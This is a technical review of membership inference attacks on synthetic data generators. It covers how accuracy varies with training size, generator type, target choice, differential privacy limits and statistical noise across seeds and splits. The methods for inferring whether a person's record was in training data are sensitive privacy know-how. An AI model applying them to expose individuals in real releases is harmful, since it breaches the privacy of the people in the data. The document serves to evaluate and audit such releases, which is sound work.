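Coscia, Ferrari and colleagues studied how the overlap between training and evaluation data affects an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Synthetic and (Un)Secure* (2025). They trained a classifier to tell real vehicle photographs in MS COCO, which served as non-members, from images the model generated from the same captions. They then tested whether it could tell MS COCO photographs from real members. They selected these members from LAION, the model's training collection, by how closely their captions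 matched those in MS COCO.

| Match between captions | Accuracy | AUC | TPR at 0.2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (similarity of at least 0.50) | 52.7% | 0.619 | 2% |
| Close (similarity of at least 0.85) | 75.6% | 0.650 | 6% |

Coscia and colleagues conclude that the attack works better when the datasets are more alike, but the accuracies overstate the difference. If they tested on 20% of each dataset, as their description suggests, non-members made up about 35% of the first test set and 72% of the second. Always answering "non-member" would give those same accuracies, so much of the apparent improvement could come from the larger share of non-members. The AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, rose by only 0.03.

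The same classifier separated generated images from real ones with 99.3% accuracy, but that success did not carry over to separating members from non-members. When the researchers trained a classifier directly on LAION and MS COCO photographs, it reached 92.7%, but it may have learned to recognise the collections. Liang and You showed in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* that the two collections are easy to tell apart. They trained an image classifier on photographs from the same sources, without access to the diffusion model, and it flagged 90% of the members and only 12% of the non-members among new images.

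## How accurate the attacks are and what changes their accuracy

Published results for distance attacks range from perfect accuracy to no better than guessing. Much of that range comes from differences in the size of the training set, how closely the generator fits its training records, and which people the researchers chose to attack.

### Training-set size and overfitting

The early evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained two GANs, PGGAN and WGAN-GP, on photographs of faces and scored each photograph by its distance to the nearest generated one. With up to 512 training images, the AUC was above 0.95 for both GANs. It fell as they added images, and PGGAN was more vulnerable than WGAN-GP on the larger sets. They reported only AUCs and did not test a threshold.

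A larger training set weakens the attack in two ways. First, a generator trained on few records can reduce its training error by reproducing each one, but with many records it does better by learning what they have in common, so members lie farther from its output. Second, non-members lie closer to the output, because a larger training set is more likely to include someone similar to them.

Hilprecht and colleagues measured the effect with a VAE and the MNIST digits. They also varied dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Their Monte Carlo attack labelled the top-scoring half of the candidates as members.

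| Training images | Units switched off | Accuracy on single images | Accuracy on sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10% | 59.9% | 99.8% |
| 12,000 | 10% | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| 24,000 | 10% | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| 6,000 | 30% | 53.2% | 78.5% |
| 6,000 | 50% | 51.5% | 64.8% |

Dropout lowered attack accuracy on single images almost as much as quadrupling the training data did. Because dropout removes units at random, the network can't depend on a particular combination of them to store an image, which favours patterns that many images share. Dropout also made the output blurrier.

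After the VAE was trained on 24,000 images, an attack that used its parameters was still right about 57% of the time on single images, so the near-chance figures don't show that the VAE had stopped memorising.

In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) ran the Monte Carlo attack on more recent generators: Diffusion-TS (a diffusion model), KoVAE (a VAE), GHOSTS (a GAN) and HALO (a language model adapted to health records). They used intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, each with nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, at ten-minute intervals over 48 hours. The attacker saw 20,000 synthetic stays and set τ at the median score of all the candidates, half of which were members. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

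| Training stays | Diffusion-TS | KoVAE | GHOSTS | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 70 | 63 | 62 |
| 50 | 100 | 59 | 54 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 54 | 47 | 50 |
| 250 | 55 | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| 500 | 49 | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 49 | 50 | 51 |

The standard error is about seven points in the first row and one in the last. The attack on Diffusion-TS goes from perfect at 100 stays to nearly useless at 250. The researchers measured overfitting directly by comparing how far training stays and held-out stays were from their nearest synthetic stay. Below 250 stays, Diffusion-TS had the largest gap between these distances of any generator.

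Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they tried fail above 500 training stays, and that such data can be regarded as anonymous under conditions a data holder can verify. However, with 8,000 training stays, their attack on HALO was 52% accurate, and the standard error was about 0.4 points. The attack probably did do better than chance, but the difference is far too small for an attacker to learn much about any one patient.

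A training set of 500 records is not necessarily large enough to be safe in other settings. With 1,000 training records, Meeus and colleagues' per-record attack on Synthpop still reached a mean AUC of 0.73 for randomly chosen people. Zhumagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that the 500-record figure may change with other data, and that attacks give only a lower bound on the risk.

The median threshold isn't always the worst case for the data holder, although the researchers describe it as one because a real attacker wouldn't know the share of members. To check that their attacks could work at all, they used the real training data in place of synthetic data. With 500 stays, the distance with reference correction had an AUC of 0.83, but the median rule flagged nobody and was 50% accurate. At least half the scores must have tied at the highest value, so none exceeded the median. An AUC that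 high means some other cut-off would have beaten guessing.

Some attacks need reference records. For these attacks, records from eICU, a database covering other US hospitals, worked about as well as held-out MIMIC-IV records, so an attacker may not need data from the hospital they are attacking.

### The choice of generator

With 100 training stays, the attack identified every member when the generator was Diffusion-TS but did little or no better than guessing against the other three generators. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar pattern in tabular data. They tested 13 methods of producing synthetic or de-identified data against 14 reconstruction attacks, which use a release and a few known facts about a person to predict the rest of their record. Success varied far more with the method than with the attack, and ranking the methods by their vulnerability to membership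 inference gave almost the same order. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, was the only synthetic data generator that memorised individuals, exposing them in the way de-identified releases do.

Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*, compared four generators on three public datasets. They trained the generators on about 21,500 records from Adult, 1,800 from COMPAS (criminal justice records) and 800 from a German credit dataset. Each synthetic dataset had as many records as its training set. They repeated the experiment on 30 random splits and reported only AUCs, so they did not test any membership threshold.

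Mixup, the simplest of the four generators, blends two real records in random proportions. Attacks on it reached an AUC of about 0.8 on the credit data, because a blend that takes nearly all its weight from one record is almost a copy of that record. Attacks on the three neural networks, TVAE, CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+, had AUCs below 0.6 on all three tables. Of the four attacks tested, the nearest-record distance was usually the most effective, ahead of the Monte Carlo count and a density-ratio attack.

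Mixup was also the most useful generator, with classifiers trained on its output performing almost as well as those trained on real data. A poor generator can reveal less. TVAE's output for COMPAS covered only part of the range of the real records, which limits how much it can reveal about the people it misses. Chen and colleagues suspected something similar of DCGAN and VAEGAN, the two GANs with the least realistic faces, whose AUCs were barely above 0.5 with 20,000 training images. A low AUC may therefore mean only that the generator is poor, so it needs to be read alongside a measure of the synthetic data's quality.

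### Which people the attack targets

The two cases above average over many people, but in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, two researchers at MOSTLY AI attacked only two records. They chose the two people with the highest vulnerability scores in a sample of 1,000 from Adult. MOSTLY AI develops TabularARGN, a neural network that fills in one column at a time, using the columns it has already filled.

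Attacks based on Hamming distance, Euclidean distance and exact matches had AUCs of about 0.53 to 0.56. The paper also gives accuracies, which require a threshold, but its description of the distance attacks doesn't explain how the researchers set it. The best attack overall used correlations between columns. It had an AUC of 0.635 and was right about 60% of the time.

The researchers credit dropout and early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out records stops improving. The VAE results make that explanation plausible, but the researchers didn't run the attacks with dropout or early stopping switched off. Their comparison with AUCs above 0.7 in other papers also mixes different generators and attacks.

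Another protection replaces rare categories and clips extreme numbers before training. A category counts as rare if it appears fewer times than a threshold, which the program picks at random between 5 and 8 for each column. In tests with this protection on, the AUCs generally fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. The two targets were chosen for their unusual values, so they stood to gain more from it than most people would.

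In a table of 10,000 loan applications, the job-title column had nearly 5,000 different values, and the synthetic records lay closer to the training records than held-out records did. After the researchers applied the same protection, merging all titles that appeared fewer than eight times, the synthetic records lay slightly farther away than the held-out records for much of the range. Dropout and early stopping alone had not done this.

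*Aim High, Stay Private* chose its targets differently, by linking records across two tables. The study followed about 600 first-year college students, using surveys and rings that record sleep and heart rate. The researchers matched survey records to ring records by week, stress score and hours of sleep. They found four matches and attacked all eight records involved. The synthetic data came from AIM, a differentially private generator, run with ε = 10.

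Six of the eight ROC curves ran close to the diagonal that represents guessing. One was slightly above it and one was below. The attack picks τ from the ROC curve, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy at that τ. It also describes a single generator trained on each full table, so it's unclear where the synthetic datasets without the target came from. People who are easy to link between two tables aren't necessarily the ones a generator exposes most.

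The choice of non-members also affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues selected training photographs in two ways. They either included every photograph of the chosen people or picked photographs at random, so that some people had pictures both in and out of the training set. All the GANs looked more vulnerable with the first method. With the second, a non-member photograph can lie close to the output because the GAN trained on other pictures of the same person. A hospital that splits its data by visit could understate its patients' risk in the same way. Zhumagambetov and colleagues avoided this by splitting by patient.

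### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy caps the accuracy of every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The common form of the definition allows a small extra probability, δ, on top of the factor of e^ε. *Aim High, Stay Private* mentions 1/n² as a typical δ for n people, or about 0.000003 for 600 people.

Take the outcome "the release makes the attacker answer 'member'". Its probability is the TPR if the target was in the training data and the FPR if not, so

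TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The guarantee also works in the other direction, for the answer "non-member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

Now let δ be 0 and suppose the target has a 50% chance of being a member. The average of the two left-hand sides is the attacker's accuracy, and the average of the two right-hand sides is e^ε times the error rate. Therefore

accuracy ≤ e^ε × (1 − accuracy)

accuracy ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

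| ε | Highest possible accuracy | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.996% |

These limits assume that ε covers the change being tested. In the membership game, the challenger swaps the target for another person. For some generators, ε covers only adding or removing one record. A swap does both, so the limit uses 2ε. At ε = 1, this raises the limit from 73% to 88%.

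Measured attack accuracy falls far below the formal limits. With ε = 1, every attack on the two TabularARGN targets was about 50% to 51% accurate. *CoRTeC* (2026) describes a nearest-record test on a release with ε = 2, where private records lay very slightly farther from the synthetic data than held-out records did, the reverse of the pattern the attack relies on. The researchers also passed off 900 real training records as synthetic to check that the attacks could detect copying. The AIM curves at ε = 10 were near the diagonal, which means close to chance, although the formal limit there allows an almost perfect attack.

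Part of the gap exists because the limit has to hold for the most exposed person and the best-informed attacker, while these attacks use a single distance. Another part may come from the generators. Golob and colleagues varied ε for six differentially private generators and found that reconstruction improved up to an ε of about 10. Raising ε a hundredfold beyond that added at most about 3.5 points. They attribute this leveling off to the limited patterns each generator can represent, so its output omits detail even when there is little noise.

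Raising ε can make one person's membership much easier to infer even when average reconstruction levels off. Over the same range of ε, Scassola and colleagues' attack on one unusual record went from near chance to clearly effective.

*Aim High, Stay Private* argues that ε = 5 is a fairly conservative choice because the attack failed at ε = 10. ε = 5 is safer than ε = 10, but the formal limit on attack accuracy is still 99.3%. The evidence for either value is almost entirely that one attack failed against eight people. At ε = 1, the formal limit itself rules out a highly accurate attack.

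The inequality can also show that a privacy guarantee is wrong. The example threshold from earlier flagged 40% of members and 10% of non-members, a ratio of 4. If a large test on new records confirmed those rates, then with δ = 0, ε would have to be at least ln 4, or about 1.4, so a generator advertised with ε = 1 for that comparison would have a bug.

### How an average can hide exposed people

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The generator has copied ten of the members exactly, and would not have produced those records without training on them. For all the other records, distance is unrelated to membership. With τ at the median distance, the attack flags all ten copied members and about half of the other records. Its expected accuracy is 50.25%, and its expected AUC is 0.505. The standard error of the accuracy is about 1.1 points, so the evaluator could not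 distinguish this result from guessing and would miss the leak.

With a stricter threshold of τ = 0, the attack flags only the ten copied members. Accuracy is still only 50.5%, but the leak shows up as a TPR of 1% at an FPR of zero.

That measure can fail too. Suppose instead that the ten members are unusual people who lie at distance 6 from the synthetic data when the generator trained on them, and at 9 when it didn't. Ten non-members are equally unusual and lie at 9. Everyone else, member or not, lies within 3. The AUC is now 0.500, and any threshold high enough to flag the ten unusual members also flags all 1,980 ordinary people. Yet a threshold of 7, applied only to the unusual people, would classify all twenty correctly. An evaluator would discover this only by training generators with and without each of them.

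Golob and colleagues found that diffusion models concentrated privacy risk on atypical people from rare demographic groups, while differentially private generators spread it evenly. Reconstruction and membership inference attacks gave conflicting signals for about a third of records.

Fantino and colleagues argue that differential privacy would bring little benefit to generators whose AUCs are already low. Their AUCs can't support that claim, because each one averages over hundreds or thousands of people, and differential privacy matters most to the few whose higher risk is not visible in the average.

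## How much results vary with seeds, splits and distance functions

Many of the results so far come from one run or a few. A program's random choices depend on a number called a seed, so a second run with another seed would give a different AUC even if nothing else changed. A difference of 0.02 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the AUC varies between such runs.

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | Moves the AUC? | Moves accuracy at τ? |
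|---|---|---|---|
| Target generator's training seed | The generator, although the private data are the same | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling of the release | The synthetic records that one trained generator produces | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow generator's seed and sampling | The threshold τ | No | Yes |
| Split of the auxiliary data | The shadow generator's members, and so τ | No | Yes |
| Test records | The members and non-members that the researcher scores | Yes | Yes |
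| Distance function | Every distance, and so the order of the records | Yes | Yes |

The shadow generator affects the AUC unless the score is the plain distance to the real release. If the attacker trains a classifier or a reference generator, the score also varies with the attacker's own seeds. Unlike the other sources of variation, the distance function is a choice, so averaging over several distance functions and adding a "±" would describe an attacker who picks one at random.

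### What a "±" covers

If an attack is repeated K times, the standard deviation of the AUCs, s, describes how far a single run typically lies from the average. The standard error of the mean, which is s/√K if the runs are independent, describes how far the average of the K runs is likely to be from the long-run average. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error but leaves the standard deviation about the same. The standard deviation is relevant to someone publishing one release, since that release is a single draw, while someone comparing two generators needs the standard error.

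Catarino, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Synthetic Smart Grid Data*, repeated their whole attack with five seeds. They attacked classifiers through their confidence values rather than by distance, but the same statistics apply to any attack. For one GAN they report a mean AUC of 0.64 with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.65. With five runs, such an interval extends 2.78 × s/√5 either side of the mean, where s is the standard deviation of the five AUCs, so s was roughly 0.012. The factor is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of s. They used 1.96 with five values when measuring the usefulness of their data, which makes an interval about 30% too narrow.

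Other error bars leave out the variation from training. A bootstrap redraws the test records with replacement many times and recomputes the AUC each time, so it measures only the noise from the choice of test records. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models, fixes one seed because repeated runs take too much compute, then bootstraps the test records.

A bootstrap standard deviation can miss most of the variation between training seeds. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, fine-tuned a language model on clinical notes and attacked it by examining the words that were hardest to predict. Their attack had an AUC of 0.884, with a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.002. When they repeated the training on the same data with two other seeds, the AUC was 0.828 and 0.827. The AUCs of the other four attacks also dropped, by about 0.06 to 0.07, but the five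 attacks ranked in the same order every time, and the best led the second best by 0.016 to 0.021.

The difference in AUC between two attacks on the same trained model can vary much less across training seeds than either AUC does, because the seed affects both attacks. The size of this reduction may be different for generators of synthetic data, but an error bar of 0.002 would be just as misleading there if the training seed mattered as much.

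Ward and colleagues' Synth-MIA benchmark lists a standard deviation after each average, for example 0.546 (0.035) for one GAN. Each standard deviation combines variation across 48 datasets with variation across five generator seeds per dataset, so it doesn't show how much the seed matters. Ward and colleagues kept each dataset's split into training and test records fixed across the five seeds, so they could have reported the seed's effect separately.

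### Noise from a finite test set

Two textbook formulas give the noise that comes from the test records alone. Suppose a researcher tests m members and n non-members, drawn independently. For an accuracy of a, the standard error is

SE(accuracy) = √(a(1 − a) / (m + n))

For an attack with no signal, the AUC has a standard error of

SE(AUC) = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

The second formula assumes that membership has no effect, so every ordering of the records by distance is equally likely. The number of member–non-member pairs in which the member is closer then has a variance of mn(m + n + 1)/12, and the AUC is that number divided by mn. With one member and one non-member, the AUC is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the formula correctly gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

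| Records in each group | SE of an accuracy near 0.5 | SE of an AUC at chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| 299 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The AUC of 0.69 in the earlier example of ten members and ten non-members is therefore only 1.4 standard errors above chance. Ties, which are common with Hamming distance on a table with few columns, make the AUC slightly less noisy than the formula suggests. If the distances took only two equally common values, the standard error would be about 13% lower.

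### Twenty splits of one release

In June 2026, Massoli and Spagnuolo of Italy's national statistics institute published unusually careful repeated tests in *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*. Their generator draws candidate records from a Bayesian network and gives each one a penalty, or "energy", which is higher for records that look implausible, lie close to a training record or resemble earlier output. It rejects exact matches with training records. A second stage picks 9,000 records from a pool of 110,000 so that their statistics match the real data.

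The "real" data were a simulated table of 10,000 hospital patients with eight columns. The researchers trained the generator on 9,000 of these patients. After removing duplicates and profiles that appeared among both members and non-members, they had 993 of each. They randomly split each group into 397 profiles for fitting the attacks, 297 for calibration and 299 for testing, and repeated this twenty times.

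The attacks used methods that included nearest-record distances, density estimates, exact matching and a random forest. Some reversed the usual rule and treated a large distance as a sign of membership, which makes sense against a generator that avoids its training records. In each split, the researchers chose the attack and its threshold on the calibration profiles, then measured the result on the test profiles.

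The chosen attack had a mean AUC of 0.498 over the twenty splits, with a standard deviation of 0.029. One reversed attack averaged 0.492 over all twenty but reached 0.548 on one split, and a researcher who had run only that split might have reported a leak. An AUC of 0.548 is two standard errors above chance. An attack with no signal would have about a 2% chance of scoring that high on one split, but about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once in twenty independent splits.

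Test-set noise explains most of the spread. With 299 profiles in each group, the formula gives a standard error of 0.024, close to the observed 0.029. But the twenty test sets came from the same 993 profiles per group, so any two share about 90 members and 90 non-members. For a fixed attack, that overlap should reduce the standard deviation across test sets to about 0.020. The extra spread probably comes from choosing and fitting the attack again on each split.

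The overlap between splits matters more for the average. Allowing for it, the average over twenty splits has a standard error of about 0.014 for a fixed attack, so the result is compatible with a true AUC from about 0.47 to 0.53. Treating the splits as independent would give a standard error of 0.029/√20 = 0.006, which is too small because more splits don't add new people. Even a single test on all 993 profiles per group would have a standard error of 0.013. Massoli and Spagnuolo call the splits "correlated repetitions" and use them only to check sensitivity to the partition.

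They also selected ten more releases from the same pool and ran the twenty splits on each. The mean AUC was 0.5005. The table gives the other averages for three ways of setting the threshold on the calibration profiles.

| Threshold rule | Balanced accuracy | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 0.501 | 45.1% | 44.9% | 0.2 points |
| FPR of 1% on calibration profiles | 0.500 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.1 points |
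| FPR of 5% on calibration profiles | 0.503 | 5.2% | 4.6% | 0.7 points |

All three rules flag members and non-members at nearly the same rate. The largest gap is 0.7 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1 point expected from a single test on all 993 profiles in each group.

The researchers checked the test with two controls. In the negative control, they trained a classifier on shuffled membership labels, so persistent success above chance would reveal a fault in the procedure. In the positive control, they attacked a release made of copied records, and the AUC was 1, so the attacks can detect wholesale copying. With 299 test profiles per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need a true AUC of about 0.56 to detect better-than-chance performance 80% of the time. The positive control doesn't show how small a leak the attacks could detect, but attacking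 releases that include copies of only 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records would.

The exclusion rule creates one such weak signal. Nine records in the main release exactly match held-out records, while none match a training record. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore treat an exact match as proof that the matched person was not in the training data. This affects roughly 1% of non-members and could raise the AUC by about 0.005, far too little to detect in these tests.

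### Separating the sources with a nested design

The average AUCs of the ten extra releases had a standard deviation of 0.008. This measures only the variation from selecting records from one pool. Massoli and Spagnuolo point out that it excludes variation from retraining the generator, rebuilding the pool and drawing a new population. Measuring the effect of retraining requires a two-level design.

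```
NESTED DESIGN
For each of G training seeds:
    Train a target generator on the same private data
    For each of R sampling seeds:
        Draw a release from that generator
        Measure the AUC on the same test records
```

Releases from one generator differ only because of sampling, so the average variance within generators, W, estimates the sampling variance. The variance between the generators' average AUCs, B, contains the effect of the training seed plus a share of the sampling noise:

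variance due to sampling = W

variance due to the training seed = B − W/R

Suppose three generators with two releases each give these AUCs.

| Generator | Release 1 | Release 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.570 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.515 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.615 |

Here W is 0.00023 and B is 0.00251, so the standard deviation is √0.00023 = 0.015 for sampling and √(0.00251 − 0.00012) = 0.049 for the training seed. Drawing twenty releases from one generator would therefore be a poor use of effort. The researcher would report a standard error of 0.015/√20 = 0.003, but another generator's result would typically differ from the average by 0.049. Training twenty generators and drawing one release from each would reduce the real standard error to about 0.011.

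Every run uses the same test records, so averaging over generators doesn't remove the noise from the choice of those records. The researcher can estimate this noise with a bootstrap that resamples people and keeps all of each person's distances together, then add its variance to the variance of the overall average.

Accuracy also depends on the shadow generators. The researcher can train H of them, calculate a threshold τ from each, and apply every τ to every release. This takes G + H training runs rather than G × H. To separate the effects of the shadow's seed and its auxiliary split, the researcher can vary one while keeping the other fixed.

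The design so far covers one private dataset. To learn how a generator behaves on other samples of people, the researcher also has to vary its training records, as Fantino and colleagues did with 30 random splits. The researcher can't separate the effect of the split from that of the seed without training with several seeds on each split.

### Equal accuracy, different people

Two runs of an attack can have the same accuracy but flag entirely different members, because accuracy depends only on how many answers are correct. For example, if each run flags 20 of 100 members and 10 of 100 non-members, both have an accuracy of 0.55, even if they flag none of the same members.

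Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, measured how often this happens. They attacked classifiers, mostly of images, and not generators. For each of seven attacks, they built several versions with the same target model and the same auxiliary data but different seeds, then compared the members that each version detected. They use three measures:

- Consistency is the average overlap between pairs of runs, where the overlap is the number of members that both runs detect divided by the number that at least one detects (the Jaccard index).
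- Coverage is the set of members that at least one run detects.
- Stability is the set of members that every run detects.

If the two runs above detect ten of the same members, they detect 30 different members between them. Their coverage is then 30, their stability is 10 and their consistency is 10/30 = 0.33.

Across six runs per attack at an FPR of 10%, the average consistency was below 0.4 for the attacks that involve random choices. At a consistency of 0.4, two equally long lists from different runs share about 57% of their names. This is well above the 0.11 expected from two unrelated lists that each contain 20% of the members, but it is low for anyone who wants to know whether a particular person is exposed.

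Wang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how each run shuffled and divided the auxiliary data. Giving all runs the same initial weights changed consistency by at most 0.05. Consistency rose by 8% to 12% when all runs shared the same shadow models and differed only in the training of the final attack classifier. Using more shadow models helped only slightly.

At stricter thresholds, the attacks rarely detected the same member in every run. For most attacks, this happened for fewer than 50 of about 15,000 members at an FPR of 1% per run, and for fewer than ten at 0.1%. Pooling detections from many runs finds more members but also adds false flags. At an FPR of 1% per run, three of the attacks each found about five times as many members this way as in a single run.

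These results don't apply directly to a distance threshold. If the score is the plain distance to a fixed release, another shadow seed can only change τ. A τ of 0.23 flags everyone that a τ of 0.20 flags, plus anyone whose distance falls between the two, so two runs that flag equally many people flag the same people. The study's only attack without randomness compares each record's error with a fixed threshold, and it also had a consistency of 1.

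The list can still change when the data holder retrains the generator or samples a new synthetic dataset for release. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), each of 16.8 million records was in the training data of about 64 language models. The attack flagged members 54% of the time on average, but for many records the result varied considerably between models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* describes similar instability when classifiers are retrained.

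Changing the score can also change which records are flagged as members. Ward and colleagues ran eight attacks, including the nearest-record distance, on synthetic tables from TabSyn, a diffusion model, and set each attack's threshold at its median score. Many pairs of attacks classified 20% to 40% of the records differently, compared with the 50% expected for two unrelated scores.

### Reporting the best of several distance functions

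A researcher who tries five distance functions on the test records and reports the highest AUC tends to overstate the leak, much as choosing τ on the test records inflates accuracy. The table gives the average highest AUC when none of the functions can distinguish members from non-members and their errors are independent.

| Distance functions tried | 299 records per group | 1,000 records per group |
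|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.527 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.536 | 0.520 |

Similar distance functions rank people similarly, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Reversing the rule whenever the AUC falls below 0.5 adds to the inflation. With 299 records per group, this reversal alone raises the average AUC of a single useless function from 0.5 to 0.519.

Ward and colleagues recommend that auditors run many attacks and report the highest score, because no attack performs best everywhere and a single one may miss a leak. In their comparison of eight attacks, the one that most often had the highest AUC did so in only 16.2% of runs, compared with 12.5% if all eight had come first equally often. This supports running several attacks, but on a small test set the highest score is partly noise.

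For a table of 1,000 rows, the Synth-MIA procedure leaves 800 members and 100 non-members for the test. The AUC then has a standard error of 0.031, and the best of ten independent attacks that guess at random would average 0.547. Synth-MIA reports average maximum AUCs of 0.536 to 0.594 for nine generators. It also reports that 2% to 5% of training records are perfectly detectable, meaning that they score above every non-member. With only 100 non-members, the best of ten random attacks would score about 3% of members above every non-member. The problem is much smaller for Synth-MIA's larger tables, so some of the leakage may well be real, but the maximum alone can't separate it from noise.

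As with the threshold, the simplest correction is to choose the distance function on one set of records and measure its AUC on another. An outside attacker can choose the function on the shadow release. Testing it once on the target release then gives an unbiased estimate of the AUC that attacker would achieve.

If there are too few records to divide, the researcher can shuffle the membership labels, recompute the AUC for every distance function, and keep the highest. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how high the best AUC gets by luck. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled maxima reach the observed maximum, that is evidence of a leak. The test takes little computation because the distances don't change, and it accounts for distance functions that give similar results. It doesn't correct the reported AUC itself, so the researcher should also publish the results for every function they tried.

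### How many seeds to run

The table gives the half-width of a 95% interval for the mean, as a multiple of the standard deviation across independent runs.

| Runs | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 × s |
| 5 | 1.24 × s |
| 10 | 0.72 × s |
| 20 | 0.47 × s |

The three AUCs that Jawad and colleagues measured for their own attack have a standard deviation of 0.033, so the interval for its long-run average runs from about 0.77 to 0.93. Narrowing it to 0.02 on either side would take about 13 seeds if that standard deviation is right. Three seeds are enough to show that training affects the AUC, but too few to measure the size of the effect. Five to ten training seeds seem a reasonable start for a generator that takes little compute to train, with more added if the interval is too wide for the decision at hand.

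A data holder who can test the exact release they will publish doesn't need new target seeds to judge it, unless they retrain on all the private records before publishing. If they make ten releases and choose the one with the lowest AUC, they should test it again on fresh records. Even if all ten leak equally, independent noise of 0.024 in each AUC will make the lowest one about 0.036 too low.

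## Leakage that a distance threshold misses

A synthetic data release can reveal that someone was in the training data even when no synthetic record lies close to theirs. Using more seeds and larger test sets gives a more precise estimate of a distance attack's accuracy, but it won't help detect a leak that leaves the distances unchanged.

### A rare value in a distant record

Suppose only one person in the private data was born in Malta, and the generator takes its list of countries from that data. It can then produce "Malta" only if it trained on this person's record, the target record. The table shows three synthetic records, with record 2 as generated after training with and without the target record.

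| Record | Age | Sex | Job | Education | Status | Born in | Columns that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 40s | F | Nurse | Degree | Married | Malta | |
| 1 | 40s | F | Clerk | School | Married | UK | 3 |
| 2, target in training data | 20s | M | Driver | School | Single | Malta | 5 |
| 2, target not in training data | 20s | M | Driver | School | Single | UK | 6 |
| 3 | 60s | F | Teacher | Degree | Widowed | UK | 4 |

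Record 1 is the nearest in both cases, at a distance of 3, so no distance threshold can tell them apart. An attacker can tell them apart by searching the release for "Malta", if they have good reason to think nobody else in the data was born there.

Yao and colleagues found a real case in the Adult census table, where only one person has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. Of the CTGAN generators trained on that person's record, 92% produced the value, and generators trained without it never did. An attack that searches for the value would therefore be right 96% of the time (the average of 92% and 100%). The synthetic records that contained the value were not the closest ones to the target.

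A distance function can detect this kind of leak only if it gives the revealing column enough weight. In the example, if a different country added more than 3 to the distance, record 2 would become the nearest record whenever the target was a member. But that weight suits only this target. Someone else might stand out by their job, or by a combination of age and education, so the attacker would have to learn which columns matter for each person. The data holder can deal with single rare values more easily, by merging them before training, as TabularARGN does.

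### The aggregate test and the threshold attack

The main subject of Yao and colleagues' paper, *The DCR Delusion*, is a different use of distance: a pass-or-fail test that companies and researchers apply to a whole release. For each synthetic record, the test takes the distance to the nearest training record. It does the same for a set of held-out real records. The release passes if

5th percentile of the synthetic distances ≥ 5th percentile of the held-out distances

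The closest synthetic records must be no closer to the training data than the closest held-out records are. This requirement differs from the threshold attack in three ways.

| | Aggregate test | Threshold attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distance measured | From each synthetic record to the nearest training record | From one real record to the nearest synthetic record |
| Comparison | Held-out records' distances to the training data | Known non-members' distances to the synthetic data |
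| Result | One verdict on the whole release | One answer per real record |

Yao and colleagues checked the aggregate test against per-record attacks. The datasets were Adult, the UK Census sample, and Bank, which lists people a Portuguese bank contacted in a marketing campaign. The generators were BayNet, CTGAN, and IndHist, which draws each column independently. For each of the nine pairs of dataset and generator, they attacked the 100 people with the highest vulnerability scores, training 1,000 shadow generators per person. They produced more than 10,000 releases in all. They also applied two stricter checks, one that counts exact copies of training records and one that compares each synthetic record's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training records.

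In seven of the nine setups, every release passed all three tests. The other two used BayNet, and 12% of the census releases and 0.4% of the Bank releases failed at least one test. Yet in most setups the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for a large share of the targets, and it exceeded 0.8 for some. Changing the percentile didn't help, because every BayNet release of Adult passed at every setting from 0 to 10.

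Some of the exposed people were not outliers. For BayNet on Adult, the researchers attacked all 1,000 people in the private data. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. Each AUC came from 1,000 releases, half of them generated with the target in the training data. The standard error at chance is about 0.018, too small for noise to explain 200 AUCs of at least 0.6.

Yao and colleagues also argue that failing the test gives little information about risk, because on the census the attack did equally well on the releases that passed and on the full set. This is weak evidence, since passing releases made up 88% of the full set.

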